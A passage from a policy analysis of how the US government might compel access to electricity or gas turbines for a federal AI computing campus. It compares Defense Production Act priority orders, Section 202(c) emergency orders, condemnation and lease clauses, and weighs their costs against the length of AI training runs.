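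A DO-rated purchase order is the strongest way to get a turbine earlier, and it has the strongest legal basis of all the options in this case. The new power plant counts as energy construction, so the finding can cover all of its turbines, including those that power the general research. The Department of Energy has delegated authority to make the finding to its Under Secretary of Energy and the director of CESER. Once the finding is made, a contracting official places the order.

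The rating would last until the manufacturer filled the order, which might still take a year or two. The campus could then use the turbines for decades. A displaced buyer would probably argue that the campus did not need the turbines so early, or that its own plant promoted national defense at least as much as the federal one.

Private buyers might lose little time. GE Vernova plans to reach an annual capacity of 30 GW by 2030, so 1 GW would be about 12 days of output. If all its turbines were interchangeable, each buyer behind the federal order would wait about 12 days longer, or 24 days if the campus needed 2 GW, like the Savannah River project. At 20 GW a year, the delays would be 18 and 37 days. But the factories make several models, so a few buyers of the model the campus ordered could wait months while others had no delay.

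One of those buyers could be a project that the government supports. MarketBeat reports that GE Vernova has a contract for almost 8 GW of equipment for a SoftBank site in Ohio, apparently the Portsmouth campus. SoftBank has paid more than half the price, and large shipments should begin in 2028 and 2029. A rated order for delivery in those years could delay a campus on Energy Department land. Officials would need a separate directive from the Commerce Department to protect SoftBank's place in the queue.

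### Turbines delivered but not installed

The company that owns a crated turbine at the private campus could refuse a rated order for it unless the company also resells turbines. The government could offer to buy the turbine and, if the owner refused, try condemnation, the court process for taking property by eminent domain. Section 647 of the Department of Energy Organization Act appears to let the Energy Secretary acquire personal property this way. The owner could argue that Congress meant the section for equipping laboratories, not for taking scarce machines from a competing project.

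The two sides would probably also dispute the price. The owner could normally recover the turbine's market value, but not the profits it lost while waiting for a replacement, perhaps until 2030 or later. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a requisitioned tugboat, the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for a price increase that its own wartime demand had caused. Private data centers have helped push up turbine prices, so the owner would have a good argument for the full market price.

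Condemnation would probably take months, and crews would then have to move the turbine and connect it to fuel and the campus. That could still be years faster than ordering a new turbine.

The table compares these options:

| Target | Strongest compulsory route | Finding needed | Who signs | Takes effect | Lasts | Likeliest challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power, in a real shortage | Section 202(c) order to the utility | Urgent grid risk that others will not fix in time | Energy Secretary | Within hours | Up to 90 days, renewable | No emergency |
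| Grid power, no wider shortage | Title I directive for the 250 MW of weapons work | Work promotes national defense, and rated orders will not secure enough | Defense Secretary for the defense finding, Energy Secretary for the directive | Probably weeks | Until the date in the directive | Title I does not cover electricity or retail customers |
| Private power plant | Section 202(c) order to the owner | Urgent grid risk that others will not fix in time | Energy Secretary | Within hours if the plant can export | Up to 90 days, renewable | Order amounts to a requisition |
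| Turbines on order | DO-rated purchase order | New power plant promotes national defense | Under Secretary of Energy or CESER director for the finding, contracting official for the order | New place in the queue at once, delivery perhaps in a year or two | Until delivery, then the turbine is federal property | Plant is not national defense, or the delivery date is too early |
| Uninstalled turbines | Condemnation | Turbine is necessary for an authorized public use | Energy Secretary, with Justice Department lawyers filing the case | Probably months | Permanently | No authority to condemn, or too little compensation |

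### If the lines cannot carry the power

The first three rows apply only if the power can reach the federal campus. Suppose the lines into it can carry only 600 MW. If the utility cut off the whole private campus for 90 days, the private company would lose 2.16 TWh, but the federal campus would receive only about 1.3 TWh. The remaining 0.86 TWh could serve other users near the private campus, but if they did not need it, power plants would sit idle.

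The Secretary would have great trouble justifying a cut of more than 600 MW to benefit the federal campus. Building more transmission lines would take far longer than an emergency order lasts. At Portsmouth, SoftBank's energy company has committed $4.2 billion to new transmission, but the local utility was still planning the first routes in March 2026, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*.

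The government could avoid the problem by moving the work to the private campus. Commerce's priority rules cover services, so a company that sells computing to outside customers might have to accept a rated order for computing, but one that trains only its own models could probably refuse.

Weapons work would need a site approved for classified data, which a commercial campus might not be. The general research would be easier to move, but the case for counting it as national defense is much weaker. The government could more easily rent computers for it at the market price.

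### Ninety days and the length of a training run

Developers rarely publish how long their newest models take to train. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 405B model took 30.84 million processor-hours in 2024, on up to 16,384 processors. If all of them ran the whole time, training took about 78 days and needed only a small fraction of 1 GW. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would rarely make sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods.

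| Use of the power | Length | Consecutive 90-day orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run as long as Llama 3.1 405B's | 78 days | 1 |
| Longer run | 180 days | 2 |
| Run near Epoch AI's limit | 14 months | 5 |
| Campus operating for 20 years | About 7,300 days | 82 |

So a single order could cover a whole training run, but only if the federal computers were installed and tested before the order began. If the campus used its full 1 GW for 20 years, it would need about 175 TWh. A 90-day order would supply 1.2% of that.

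A court ruling halfway through a training run would not necessarily waste the electricity already used. Developers regularly save a model's progress so that they can restart after an interruption. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3. If the government lost its electricity supply on day 60, it could resume training later or at another site. The private company could save its progress too, which would make it harder for the company to argue that a brief loss of electricity had caused permanent harm, though it would still lose time to its competitors.

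### A shortage of the government's own making

The private company could object to an emergency order by arguing that the grid had enough power until the government built a 1 GW campus, so the government would be declaring a shortage it had created.

The objection would be even stronger if the grid had 400 MW to spare before the federal campus opened. The weapons work needs only 250 MW, so the utility could supply all of it without taking power from other customers. The general research would cause the entire 600 MW shortage, which the Energy Department could avoid by delaying that part of the campus.

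The government can reply that a defense need may be real even if the government caused it. Its own aircraft orders drove up the demand for aluminum in 1941, and the Federal Power Commission still ordered utilities to supply the aluminum plants. Section 202(c) covers a "sudden increase in the demand" for electricity, whoever caused it. The government could add that private companies account for most of the planned demand in the Savannah River basin.

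The reply would be convincing if the need were unexpected. If inspectors found a possible fault in a deployed warhead, a weapons laboratory might need far more computing within weeks. Government ownership of the laboratory would then matter little. The reply would be weaker for a planned campus, especially if the Energy Department's records showed that, to save money, it had turned down a private power plant or a later opening date. A court would then have good reason to see the shortage as the result of a choice rather than an emergency.

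The objection matters less under Title I, which does not require an emergency. A factory's full order book is a reason to use a priority rating, even if the government could have ordered earlier. To issue an allocation directive, the Energy Department would still have to show that rated orders were not enough.

### What it would cost to buy the power or the turbines

At an assumed wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour, 2.16 TWh would cost $108 million. The private company would want much more than that to shut down willingly, because its expensive computers would sit idle.

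The developer of the Paducah campus expects to spend $100 billion on 1.8 GW, about 70% of it on servers, chips and other equipment, according to WTOP News. That is nearly $39 billion of equipment per gigawatt. If the equipment lasts five years, leaving one gigawatt's worth idle for 90 days wastes roughly $1.9 billion of its value, almost 18 times the cost of the electricity.

An order under section 202(c) would not remove that cost, and most of it would fall on the private company unless a court awarded compensation. The federal campus presumably has similar computers, which would sit idle without the power. Moving 1 GW to it would therefore benefit the country only if the federal work was worth more than the private work it stopped. A voluntary deal would test this, because officials would have to decide whether the federal work was worth at least $1.9 billion to them.

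Compelling a turbine sale differs less from an ordinary purchase, because the government pays the manufacturer's normal price either way. MarketBeat reports that GE Vernova's prices on new contracts are 10% to 20% higher than at the end of 2025.

The government could also buy a place in the queue from a company that no longer needs it. T&D World's *FERC Orders “Aggressive Targeted Action” to Speed Power to Support Data Centers* cites a JP Morgan estimate that developers canceled at least 20 projects, worth almost $42 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. It also reports that construction had not begun on about 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027. Some of those developers may have turbines or delivery dates to sell, if their contracts allow it.

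The cheapest protection may be a lease clause that lets the government use part of the site's electricity or computing in a defense emergency, at a price set in advance. The Energy Department could ask for one at Savannah River, where it owns the land and had not agreed final terms with Amentum when it announced the company's selection in July. Amentum would probably want lower rent or some other benefit in return. The government could then claim the electricity under the contract without proving a grid emergency or taking it from another company.
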